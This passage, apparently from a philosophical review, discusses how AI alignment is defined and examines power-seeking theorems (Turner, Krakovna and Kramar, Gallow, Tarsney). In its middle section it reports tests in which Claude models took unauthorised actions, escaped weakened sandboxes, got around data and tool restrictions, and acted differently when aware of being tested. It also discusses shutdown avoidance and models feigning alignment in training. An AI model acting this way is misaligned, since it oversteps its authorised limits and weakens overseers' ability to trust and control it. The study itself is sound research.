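Using designers' intentions as the standard doesn't by itself avoid the problems with human values. A company may want its software agent to finish jobs without bothering the customer, but also to stop whenever it reaches something it has no permission to open. These intentions conflict when the agent needs a file that it has no permission to open but that somebody has carelessly left unprotected. If there is no fact about what a person values, there may also be no fact about which of the two intentions the company really has.

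But a person can have a clear intention without ranking her options consistently. Someone who prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A can still intend that her AI agent not sign a lease without asking her. If it signs one without asking, it has gone against her intention, whichever flat it chose. To have that intention, she needs a settled attitude only to that act, not a settled ranking of the flats.

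The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that people cannot learn to make a very powerful AI do anything safely before directing it towards human values. He was responding to people who hoped to work in that order. They could test their success with a task Yudkowsky had proposed: putting two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without killing everyone as a side effect. An AI that could do this and leave the rest of the world alone would seem to be aligned before anyone had told it what people value.

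Armstrong objected that the AI can't leave the rest of the world alone, because everything it does has side effects. Its makers want it to avoid large or dangerous ones, but physical measurements can't identify them. Suppose its work slightly shifts the Earth's balance, enough to noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace far less mass, so an AI that cared only about physical disturbance might kill everyone to correct the orbits. People are indifferent to most chaotic changes in the weather but care a great deal about who owns what. Once the strawberries are on the plate, the AI must also decide which people, if any, may use the extraordinary machines it built. Armstrong concluded that every decision involves a trade-off among things people care about, so the AI has to learn human values from the start.

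Armstrong's critics agreed that a safe AI would need to know something about human values, but denied that it would need to know all of them. A good personal assistant knows roughly what her employer would find unacceptable and asks when she is unsure, without having a complete theory of his values. Armstrong offered a harder case, in which the AI's actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design will put the world in an unfamiliar situation. One critic thought the assistant's method still worked, and that the AI should explain the likely consequences truthfully and let people choose. If their answer depends on the order of its questions, it should ask how they would like to be consulted, and if that doesn't help either, it can choose at random or take an average.

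Random choice may be acceptable when people have no settled view, since it doesn't go against anything they intend, but it would be a strange way to decide the future of a planet. An AI that frames the questions also has considerable influence over the answers. It could gradually change what people want and then do exactly what they ask. Intent alignment protects people from this only if they already have firm wishes about how the AI may influence them.

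Armstrong was right that "large" and "dangerous" have no meaning apart from what matters to people, but this doesn't show that an AI needs a full account of human values for every task. His argument gets stronger as the system gets more powerful. An AI that supplies two towns with electricity has to make few trade-offs between things people value, while one that could rebuild the planet would make them constantly. At that scale, following people's intentions might require nearly as much knowledge of their values as sharing those values would.

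Carlsmith dealt with vagueness by relying on clear cases, such as theft, lying and resistance to being shut down, which violate designers' intentions on almost any reading. Managers who disagree about much else still don't want an AI agent to empty their company's bank account. Clear cases cover much of what the power-seeking argument depends on, because an AI could hardly take control from people who objected without doing some of these things.

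Carlsmith's list doesn't cover power that an AI gains by permitted means. A system told to make money might grow rich lawfully, persuade politicians with true statements and become so useful that people depended on it too much to switch it off. Its designers may never have considered whether they intended that. The acts that are on the list don't always violate designers' intentions, either. In a cybersecurity exercise, the task may be to break into a computer, which violates the organisers' intentions only if the break-in goes beyond what they authorised.

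### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

In a 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argued that an AI could follow instructions safely without having very human-like motives. He was answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe that today's training methods give AI systems strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would destroy everything people value. Carlsmith accepted, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a worthless future if a system pursues them hard enough. But he thought safety depends mainly on whether an AI rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, when it has the chance to take them. Perfect long-term goals wouldn't guarantee that it rejects them, because power is useful for good ends too, and so by the usual argument even an AI with exactly the right values would take over.

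He imagined one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI would be dangerous only if the concepts differed in a situation that it actually encounters and in which dishonesty would help it gain power. Human concepts of honesty also vary, and two honest people can disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases but still behave alike in everyday life.

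Carlsmith compared the task to recognising cats in photographs. Image classifiers do this well, although they are fooled by some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a more accurate concept of a cat, because the search would exploit any error in the concept. An honest person rules out dishonest options and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action. Carlsmith hoped that an AI could rule out attempts to seize power in a similar way.

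Carlsmith admitted that a filter can fail. An AI with a long-term goal and a strong aversion to lying may find a way to take over without lying, a problem called the "nearest unblocked neighbour". He also thought absolute prohibitions were probably a bad idea. The AI's aversion to actions such as lying would have to be strong enough to outweigh the attractions of power, but not so strong that the AI became too cautious to be useful. Somebody has to decide how strong to make it, and that decision involves some of Armstrong's trade-offs again.

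Strange motives also make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Carlsmith thought it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives to restrain AI systems smarter than people, and was more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability. His argument allows an AI's motives to differ more from human ones, but it still assumes that people can say, at least in the important cases, which actions break their instructions.

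### Authorisation in recent tests

Laboratories and evaluators now often use authorisation as their standard. The incident that Christiano described in Toronto took place during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took "unsanctioned actions", or actions beyond the evaluation's intended scope, in nine of 43 runs. That scope included hacking the simulated network but not deceiving a real software maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly defines alignment in terms of whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people have given it.

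*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated copies of the test to examine whether the model had misunderstood the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. A model that honestly mistook what the evaluators wanted could still be intent-aligned. These results make such a mistake a less likely explanation, although a model that answers a question correctly may not have been using the answer when it acted.

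In a later test, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. As 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, they distinguished between trying to reach outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation, and counted only the last as misaligned. The newest models, including Mythos 5.2, reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

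Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, had already reported the improvement when Anthropic released the model earlier in November. But Mythos 5.2 can still appear to fail in more than a fifth of cases or in fewer than one in fifty, depending on which acts count as failures. None of these ways of counting failures requires a theory of human values, though someone has to judge what "reasonable" authorisation is.

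When the researchers described the sandbox and its limits, and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. So much of this behaviour depended on how fully people had expressed their intentions. But the low failure rates may not carry over to ordinary use. cheema (2026) noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice it made.

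The same standard appears in reports of behaviour outside these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic found that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, so it counted the actions as failures because they were unintended, regardless of how much harm they did.

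Laboratories haven't given up on values altogether. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, contains rules about conduct, including a rule, quoted in cheema, that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But Anthropic also writes there that it wants Claude to have good values, which go beyond what the company's tests of authorisation measure.

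### Official definitions of "loss of control"

Official definitions of loss of control generally describe who can direct or stop an AI system and don't mention values. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, the risk is that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar definition, but covers both people passively giving up control and AI systems undermining it. It also includes loss of control that people could cause by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, so its definition is broader than Carlsmith's unintended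 power-seeking.

An observer could apply any of these definitions without ranking possible futures. The same is true of a warning sign in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*: an AI system tries to obtain outside resources "beyond authorized boundaries".

Officials also refer to intentions and values when they explain why control might be lost. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the international report's definition of misaligned systems as those whose goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". Developers and users can at least state what they intend, even if they sometimes disagree. Society has no single mind, so identifying its intention means combining the wishes of people who want different things.

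The European code lists misalignment with "human intent or values" as a possible cause of loss of control, and elsewhere lists misalignment with intent and with values as separate tendencies. Its example of misalignment with values is disregard for fundamental rights. EU law sets out those rights, so a company can check a model against them without first working out what humanity values.

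## Theorems on optimal policies and the step to actual power-seeking

Standards such as authorisation help people judge what an AI system does, but the power-seeking argument also needs a reason to expect a system to seek power. Bostrom and Carlsmith argued informally that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Sceptics such as Pinker suspected that such arguments project human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the informal claim with a mathematical one. The final version, published in 2021, proved that under certain conditions, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have.

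### States, rewards and optimal policies

The proofs concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making choices one step at a time. The model has a finite set of states the world can be in, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is a complete arrangement of the maze, the player and the ghosts, and the actions are the directions the player can move.

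A reward function *R* gives each state a number. It represents the agent's goal, much as a utility function does, except that the agent collects a reward at every step. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 when γ is 0.5, and about 7.8 when γ is 0.99. "Little discounting" means that γ is close to 1.

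A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. *V*(*s*) is the highest expected total the agent can get starting from state *s*.

Turner and colleagues took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, a definition they borrowed from philosophy. They measured it by averaging the best attainable total over many reward functions:

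POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average reward per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another, in this sense, if it leads to states with higher POWER on average.

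### One ending or three

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway, from which it can reach B, C or D and stay there for good. The fork and the hallway have rewards of 0.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. With little discounting, the extra step through the hallway hardly matters, so the agent should go wherever the 4 is. The 4 is at A in 6 of the assignments, so going right is optimal in the other 18.

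Heavier discounting changes the count, because the agent reaches A one step sooner than it could reach B, C or D. Going right is better only if γ times the best reward on the right is more than the reward at A. When γ is 0.6, a reward of 4 on the right is discounted to 2.4, so the agent should go left whenever A has a reward of 3 or 4. Going right is optimal in only 12 of the 24 cases.

To work out POWER, we draw the four rewards independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. At A, the agent can get only A's reward, which averages 1/2. In the hallway, it can choose the best of three rewards. The average maximum of *n* such draws is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the hallway has a POWER of 3/4.

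That comparison depends on a distribution that treats all the states alike. If every reward function in the distribution gave reward only at A, then A would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most" differently. They took a reward function, listed every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, and counted how many rearrangements favoured each action. An action is optimal for most reward functions, in their sense, if it wins or ties this count whichever reward function they start from. The 24 assignments are such a list, except that the full list also rearranges the rewards of the fork and the hallway. With little discounting, those two rewards don't affect which action is optimal, and the share stays at three-quarters.

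### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

One group of results holds at every discount rate. Suppose the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, meaning that swapping some states' labels would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the agent has no other way to reach those futures, the action that leaves more options is optimal for most reward functions. That action also tends to lead to more power.

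The proof swaps rewards to turn each reward function that makes the narrower choice better into another that makes the wider choice better. The narrower choice therefore can't be better under more reward functions than the wider one. The fork doesn't quite meet the condition because its left branch has no hallway, which is why the count could fall to 12 out of 24 when γ was 0.6.

The same result also applies to harmless behavior. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it removes options and gains the robot nothing it couldn't get later.

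Exact copies are rare, so a second group of results concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward, not the states they pass through on the way. These agents tend to end up in whichever region contains more places to settle. Shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown if there are other places to settle. In Pac-Man, walking into a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of endings available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's real scoring.

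These agents tend to avoid shutdown because any particular ending is unlikely to be the best of the many available, not because shutdown is bad for them. For the same reason, a robot will tend not to stand forever on one particular spot. But the robot can step onto that spot and leave again, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

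Optimal policies don't always seek power, so the theorems aren't true by definition. In one counterexample, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet with random rewards north-east is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going north is a detour for most goals.

### Agents that don't choose optimally

Turner and colleagues noted that their formula for power can overstate what a limited agent can do. For example, some policy wins the lottery, because a player could write down the winning numbers, but nobody would say that the player has the power to win. They suggested replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows, which means an agent can gain power by learning. Suppose there are five possible endings with uniform random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that wanders at random gets 1/2 on average, one that has learned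 how to reach three of the endings gets 3/4, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality from the theorems. It considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, suppose Pac-Man can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders make the ghost best, and four make a fruit best. Each order that makes the ghost best can be turned into two that make a fruit best, by swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged into *n* settings that lead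 to the larger set, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set.

The condition is easy to meet, and some of the procedures that meet it are hardly agents. One picks an ending at random. Another takes a number from one to six and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is one. Neither makes plans or has any use for power. Both usually keep Pac-Man alive because more of the outcomes, or more of the numbers, lead to survival. "Seek" therefore has a much weaker meaning here than in Carlsmith's argument, which is about systems that plan strategically.

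Turner and Tadepalli connected their theorem to machine learning through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that was hard for AI. An algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards for collecting swords or keys couldn't redirect it to other rooms. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explored well enough to be highly retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful method is one that developers can apply to many tasks. If so, the agents of 2022 were safe partly because they were incompetent. But they wrote that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and don't apply if an AI's decisions aren't retargetable.

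### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random from all possible ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this by considering only goals that fit what an agent did in training. For instance, one agent learned to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

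Suppose a trained agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down brings a reward only once, while carrying on lets the agent reach nine other states and return to any of them repeatedly. If γ is high enough for repeated visits to add up to more than a single one, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that of each of the nine states. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one of the nine then makes it better to carry on. The nine swaps produce nine different goals, all of which still fit the training, because the agent never visited these states in training. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least nine favour avoiding it, which is at least 90% of the total. With *n* states, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

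Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assumed that the agent learns a goal, that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. Together, these assumptions mean that training has no influence on how the agent values the new states. A robot that had accepted shutdown in a thousand kitchens would be as likely to resist it in its first hospital as one that had never encountered an off switch. Krakovna and Kramar also assumed that no reward is negative, so continuing never lowers the agent's total reward. An agent that lost reward with every extra step might prefer to stop.

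The theorem shows that good behaviour in training can't by itself rule out a goal that favours resistance elsewhere. The figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) is much less informative about real systems, because it depends on a particular rule for choosing goals, and nobody has shown that training follows that rule.

### A way of counting AI goals

A state in Turner and colleagues' theorems might include people, as a state in Pac-Man includes ghosts, but the mathematics does not represent their intentions, interests or power. The same results would hold in a universe with no people, and the proofs do not depend on human preferences being complete or free of cycles.

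The theorems depend on a way of counting possible AI goals. Turner and colleagues counted every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but acknowledged in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. They also pointed out that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, though it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Leaving people out also limits what the theorems can show about disempowerment. An agent's POWER depends on what it can achieve, and one agent can gain power without anyone else losing any. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that discount future rewards very little would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but wrote that they didn't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking tends to disempower others.

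### From useful to pursued

Thorstad divided Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into separate claims. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The power-seeking argument requires a stronger claim than either, which Thorstad called catastrophic goal pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

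An agent won't necessarily pursue something that would help it realise its goals, because pursuing it takes time and other resources. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow observed in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, since he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its own intelligence or stockpile resources would only delay the milk.

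Pursuing a goal also doesn't imply pursuing it catastrophically. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which want power but don't destroy every competitor, since a state may also care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Thorstad uses the example of a bank robbery to make a similar point about individuals.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that the theorems support the wrong claim. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument has to show that agents would disempower humanity. In his June 2026 version, Thorstad added that shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument. It would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI was trying, since an agent might equally avoid shutdown to keep saving whales.

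He is right that the theorems don't prove catastrophic goal pursuit, but he understates what shutdown avoidance would establish. Carlsmith counts resisting shutdown as a clear case of unintended behaviour, so an AI that resisted in order to save whales would already support the premise that Thorstad named Power-Seeking. Whether this behaviour would grow until people lost control of the world is a separate question. Thorstad noted, drawing on Gallow's work, that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

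### Gallow's shorter list

Gallow examined goal pursuit directly. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires were a random sample from all possible desires, and asked which choices this would make more likely. He doubted that training would produce random desires but granted it for the sake of argument. He also set a low bar for calling a choice convergent, requiring only that Sia choose it with a probability above 1/*n* when she had *n* options.

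In his model, Sia's desires are random. On average, no possible world is worth more to her than another, high and low values are equally likely, and learning how much she wants one world reveals nothing about how much she wants any other. In any single choice between two actions, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is as likely to prefer pausing to turn humanity's atoms into something else as she is to prefer to keep calculating digits of pi.

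When there are at least three options, Sia's choice can be biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose her desire for each world varies around the same average with a standard deviation of σ. The expected utility of an action that is certain to produce one world then also has a standard deviation of σ. An action that gives each of two worlds an even chance averages two independent desires, so its expected utility has a standard deviation of only about 0.71σ. The certain action is therefore more likely to have the highest expected utility of all the options, and also more likely to have the lowest. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration of three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

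Gallow found two other biases, one towards preserving the agent's present desires and one towards choices that give it more choices later. He found no bias towards surviving, thinking better, or acquiring new technology or resources. Protecting its own life might even leave more to chance than ending it, since a highly disruptive agent makes the future harder to predict. The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

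The bias towards later choices agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. Unlike their model, Gallow's lets Sia care about what she does as well as where she ends up. For example, an agent at the fork might dislike walking through hallways, or an agent devoted to pi might resent time away from calculating. Turner and colleagues could include such preferences only by treating them as differences between states, which would change the states they had to count.

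Some people have objected to Gallow that a superintelligence would seek power anyway because gaining it would cost so little. He replied that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection already assumes something about Sia's desires. This reply works against anyone who claims to know nothing about those desires. It is weaker given evidence about how developers trained a particular system, since that evidence may show what the system treats as a cost. An agent's opportunities also matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues that convergence is more likely to predict behaviour when agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power.

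### Counts and probabilities

The number of rearrangements that favour an action also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad's Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is the best choice under most reward functions.

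If the left side of the fork offered a choice of nine harmless endings instead of A, all reached as quickly as B, C and D, the best of the twelve endings would be on the left in three-quarters of the assignments, whereas the best of the original four was on the right in three-quarters of them.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems face an awkward choice. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states reveals little about which they will choose, and the original counting argument that agents will avoid shutdown is just as doubtful. Defenders can reasonably choose the second answer, but they must then explain which differences between outcomes an AI is likely to care about. That requires an assumption about the AI's goals, which the theorems were meant to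 avoid.

Thorstad also objects with an example about his own character. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more rearrangements that favour crime. These possible rearrangements don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because they play no part in his thinking and his upbringing could not easily have produced most of them. Similarly, an AI's preference for accepting shutdown need not be a matter of luck if its training reliably encouraged it.

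Turner came to have similar doubts about his own work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he classed both of his papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". One reason was that he no longer thought reward functions describe the goals of trained systems. He argued that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls how strongly each experience changes a network. The network won't necessarily learn to seek reward, so the optimal policy for a reward function may reveal little about the system that training produces.

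Turner also quoted an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against predicting what training will produce by counting the possible results. In practice, networks learn to add four-digit numbers from a set of examples, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples perfectly get most other sums wrong. Someone who counted those functions would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. That prediction is wrong because the count weights every function equally, while training strongly favours some over others.

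Belrose and Pope were criticising a different conclusion, that training tends to produce AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own. But their objection applies just as well to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. It undermines the step from counting possible goals to assigning them probabilities, but it doesn't show that training favours safe goals. Turner said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy.

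He also limited his claim to systems trained mainly on text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback. A reader asked about systems trained for a very long time, with rewards for results, until they learn to pursue outcomes in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, since developers who train a system to act as an agent may well succeed, and its aims could be broad, but he wasn't convinced that disaster would be the default result. This concession matters more as developers train and sell more systems to act as agents.

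### What training on human data changes

In 2024, Thorstad also objected that the theorems are neutral about designers. They show that many reward functions would be dangerous, but he thought the important question was which ones people will actually produce. He added that the theorems describe agents with no grasp of morality. And he thought it odd to imagine a system clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe how it thinks.

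In his 2026 version, Thorstad tested the point on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He used an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it suggested sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all living people, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

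Thorstad took this as evidence that language models don't pursue badly worded goals as literally as Russell's imagined system does. He gave a similar answer to the example of the agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. That agent was very simple, he argued, whereas a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

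Thorstad acknowledged that GPT-4o was far from the best model even when he questioned it, and much stronger models now act on computer networks as well as answer questions. Their behaviour in 2026 gives a reason to distrust evidence from answers alone, because simulated hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed that a model can say an attack would harm real people and still carry it out. However, later Claude models misused access outside their sandboxes far less often than Mythos 5 did, so developers seem able to improve conduct as well as answers. The models in these tests were completing assigned tasks and did not try to gain lasting power, so the tests provide no direct evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit.

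*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more worrying account of what training might do. Suppose a system already has broad misaligned goals and expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well while they are watching and earn high rewards, so training will strengthen the misaligned goals that led it to behave well. Once it recognises that training is over, it may seek power more openly. This is a good reason not to expect human feedback to remove misaligned goals automatically, but we still need a separate argument for why a system trained largely on human writing would acquire such goals.

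Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to that. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, current methods could give superintelligent systems an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can't easily predict or shape. If they are right, it makes sense to consider a wide range of goals, but it doesn't follow that all of them are equally likely. Someone who can't predict tomorrow's temperature in London can still be confident that it is more likely to be 10 degrees than 50.

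Human values become relevant again when estimating how likely different goals are, because they influence what an AI learns. An AI's goals depend partly on what people have written, which answers they have rated highly and which behaviour they have rewarded. These human judgements can affect a system even when they conflict. People who disagree about taxes, religion and animal welfare have still written a great deal condemning mass poisoning and almost nothing in its favour. A model can learn that pattern without finding a consistent ranking behind it. Where people contradict themselves or one another, the data give less reason to expect one goal rather than another.

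Thorstad's stronger definition of misalignment, "catastrophic underweighting", also uses values as a standard, because applying it requires a view about how much an AI ought to mind disempowering people. His alternative, "rapid swamping", applies when an AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people. This definition avoids that judgement if the disvalue is the one the AI itself assigns, because it then describes only the AI's own preferences. For example, an AI that values disempowering people at −100 and each new data centre at 1 would disempower people in exchange for 101 data centres. Someone could predict this without deciding whether −100 was the right figure, or whether any figure could be right.

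Catastrophic goal pursuit can also be restated without the word "catastrophically", as the prediction that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Supporting that prediction requires evidence about the goals that training actually produces and the opportunities that AI systems will have. Counting reward functions doesn't provide evidence about either.

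## Whether power can be compared without knowing anyone's goals

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. If we could rank positions by how much power they give without knowing anyone's goals, we could check this premise without knowing anything about human values. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney worked out how far such a ranking can go. He was writing about AI systems rather than people. He wanted to know whether systems with unknown goals tend to choose power, so he needed a definition of power that didn't depend on their goals.

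### Power as a set of lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a town has an empty site that could become a park, a school, a factory or a car park. If the council draws one of these uses from a hat, the lottery gives each use a probability of 1/4. An official with some influence can bring about different lotteries by acting in different ways.

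Tarsney identified an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can bring about through the plans open to it, including plans that involve tossing a coin. More power means a larger set, and Tarsney defined four ways in which one set can be larger than another. For each, he asked whether an agent with unknown goals would tend to choose the larger set.

His agent maximises expected utility, cares only about final outcomes, and picks at random between equally good options. He expresses ignorance about its goals as three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

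### Four ways for one set to be larger

The simplest comparison is by inclusion, where one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one official can choose the park or the school, while another can choose the park, the school or the factory. An agent that likes the factory best will want the wider choice, and any other agent will be indifferent. If no two uses have the same utility, two-thirds of agents with unknown goals will choose the wider set, counting the indifferent agents that pick it at random. Tarsney proved that when one set includes another, agents with unknown goals are always more likely than not to choose the larger one, though they aren't certain to.

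Interiority is more demanding, because the larger set must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. An official who can raise the chance of any of the four uses above 1/4 has more power in this sense than one who must accept the draw from the hat, because she can improve the chances of whichever use she likes best. Tarsney proved that an agent with unknown goals is practically certain to choose the larger set when this condition holds, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving this kind of advantage because they help with almost any goal.

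Gaining some possibilities usually means giving up others, so neither relation will often hold exactly. Tarsney therefore tried a comparison, called permuted inclusion, that ignores which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. One set of outcomes is larger than another if swapping the names of some outcomes would make it include the other. A choice between the factory and the car park is larger than the certainty of a park, because swapping the names "park" and "factory" makes the park one of the two options.

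An agent with unknown goals is never less likely to choose the larger set in this sense, but it isn't always more likely to. In Tarsney's counterexample, one position gives a fixed lottery, while the other offers a choice between two:

| | Park | School | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Choice: lottery A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Choice: lottery B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

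Swapping the park and the school turns the fixed lottery into lottery A, so the position with a choice is larger because it also offers an extra lottery. But anyone who prefers the park to the school will take the fixed lottery, and anyone who prefers the school will take the position with a choice. The extra lottery helps only people who would have chosen that position anyway, so the two positions are equally likely to be chosen.

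Permuted interiority removes this problem by requiring the smaller set, after the swap, to lie strictly inside the larger one. Agents with unknown goals are then more likely than not to choose the larger set, though an agent may choose the smaller one if it wants an outcome that is easier to get from the position with less power.

Gallow warned earlier that some definitions of power make its usefulness true but uninteresting. Tarsney granted that his first two results are elementary, but thought they supported some more specific claims about instrumental convergence. For example, a dead agent can bring about only one lottery, whatever happens without it. A living agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so it has at least as much power as a dead one. Free information never reduces power either, because an agent can ignore it.

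### A veto and a boost

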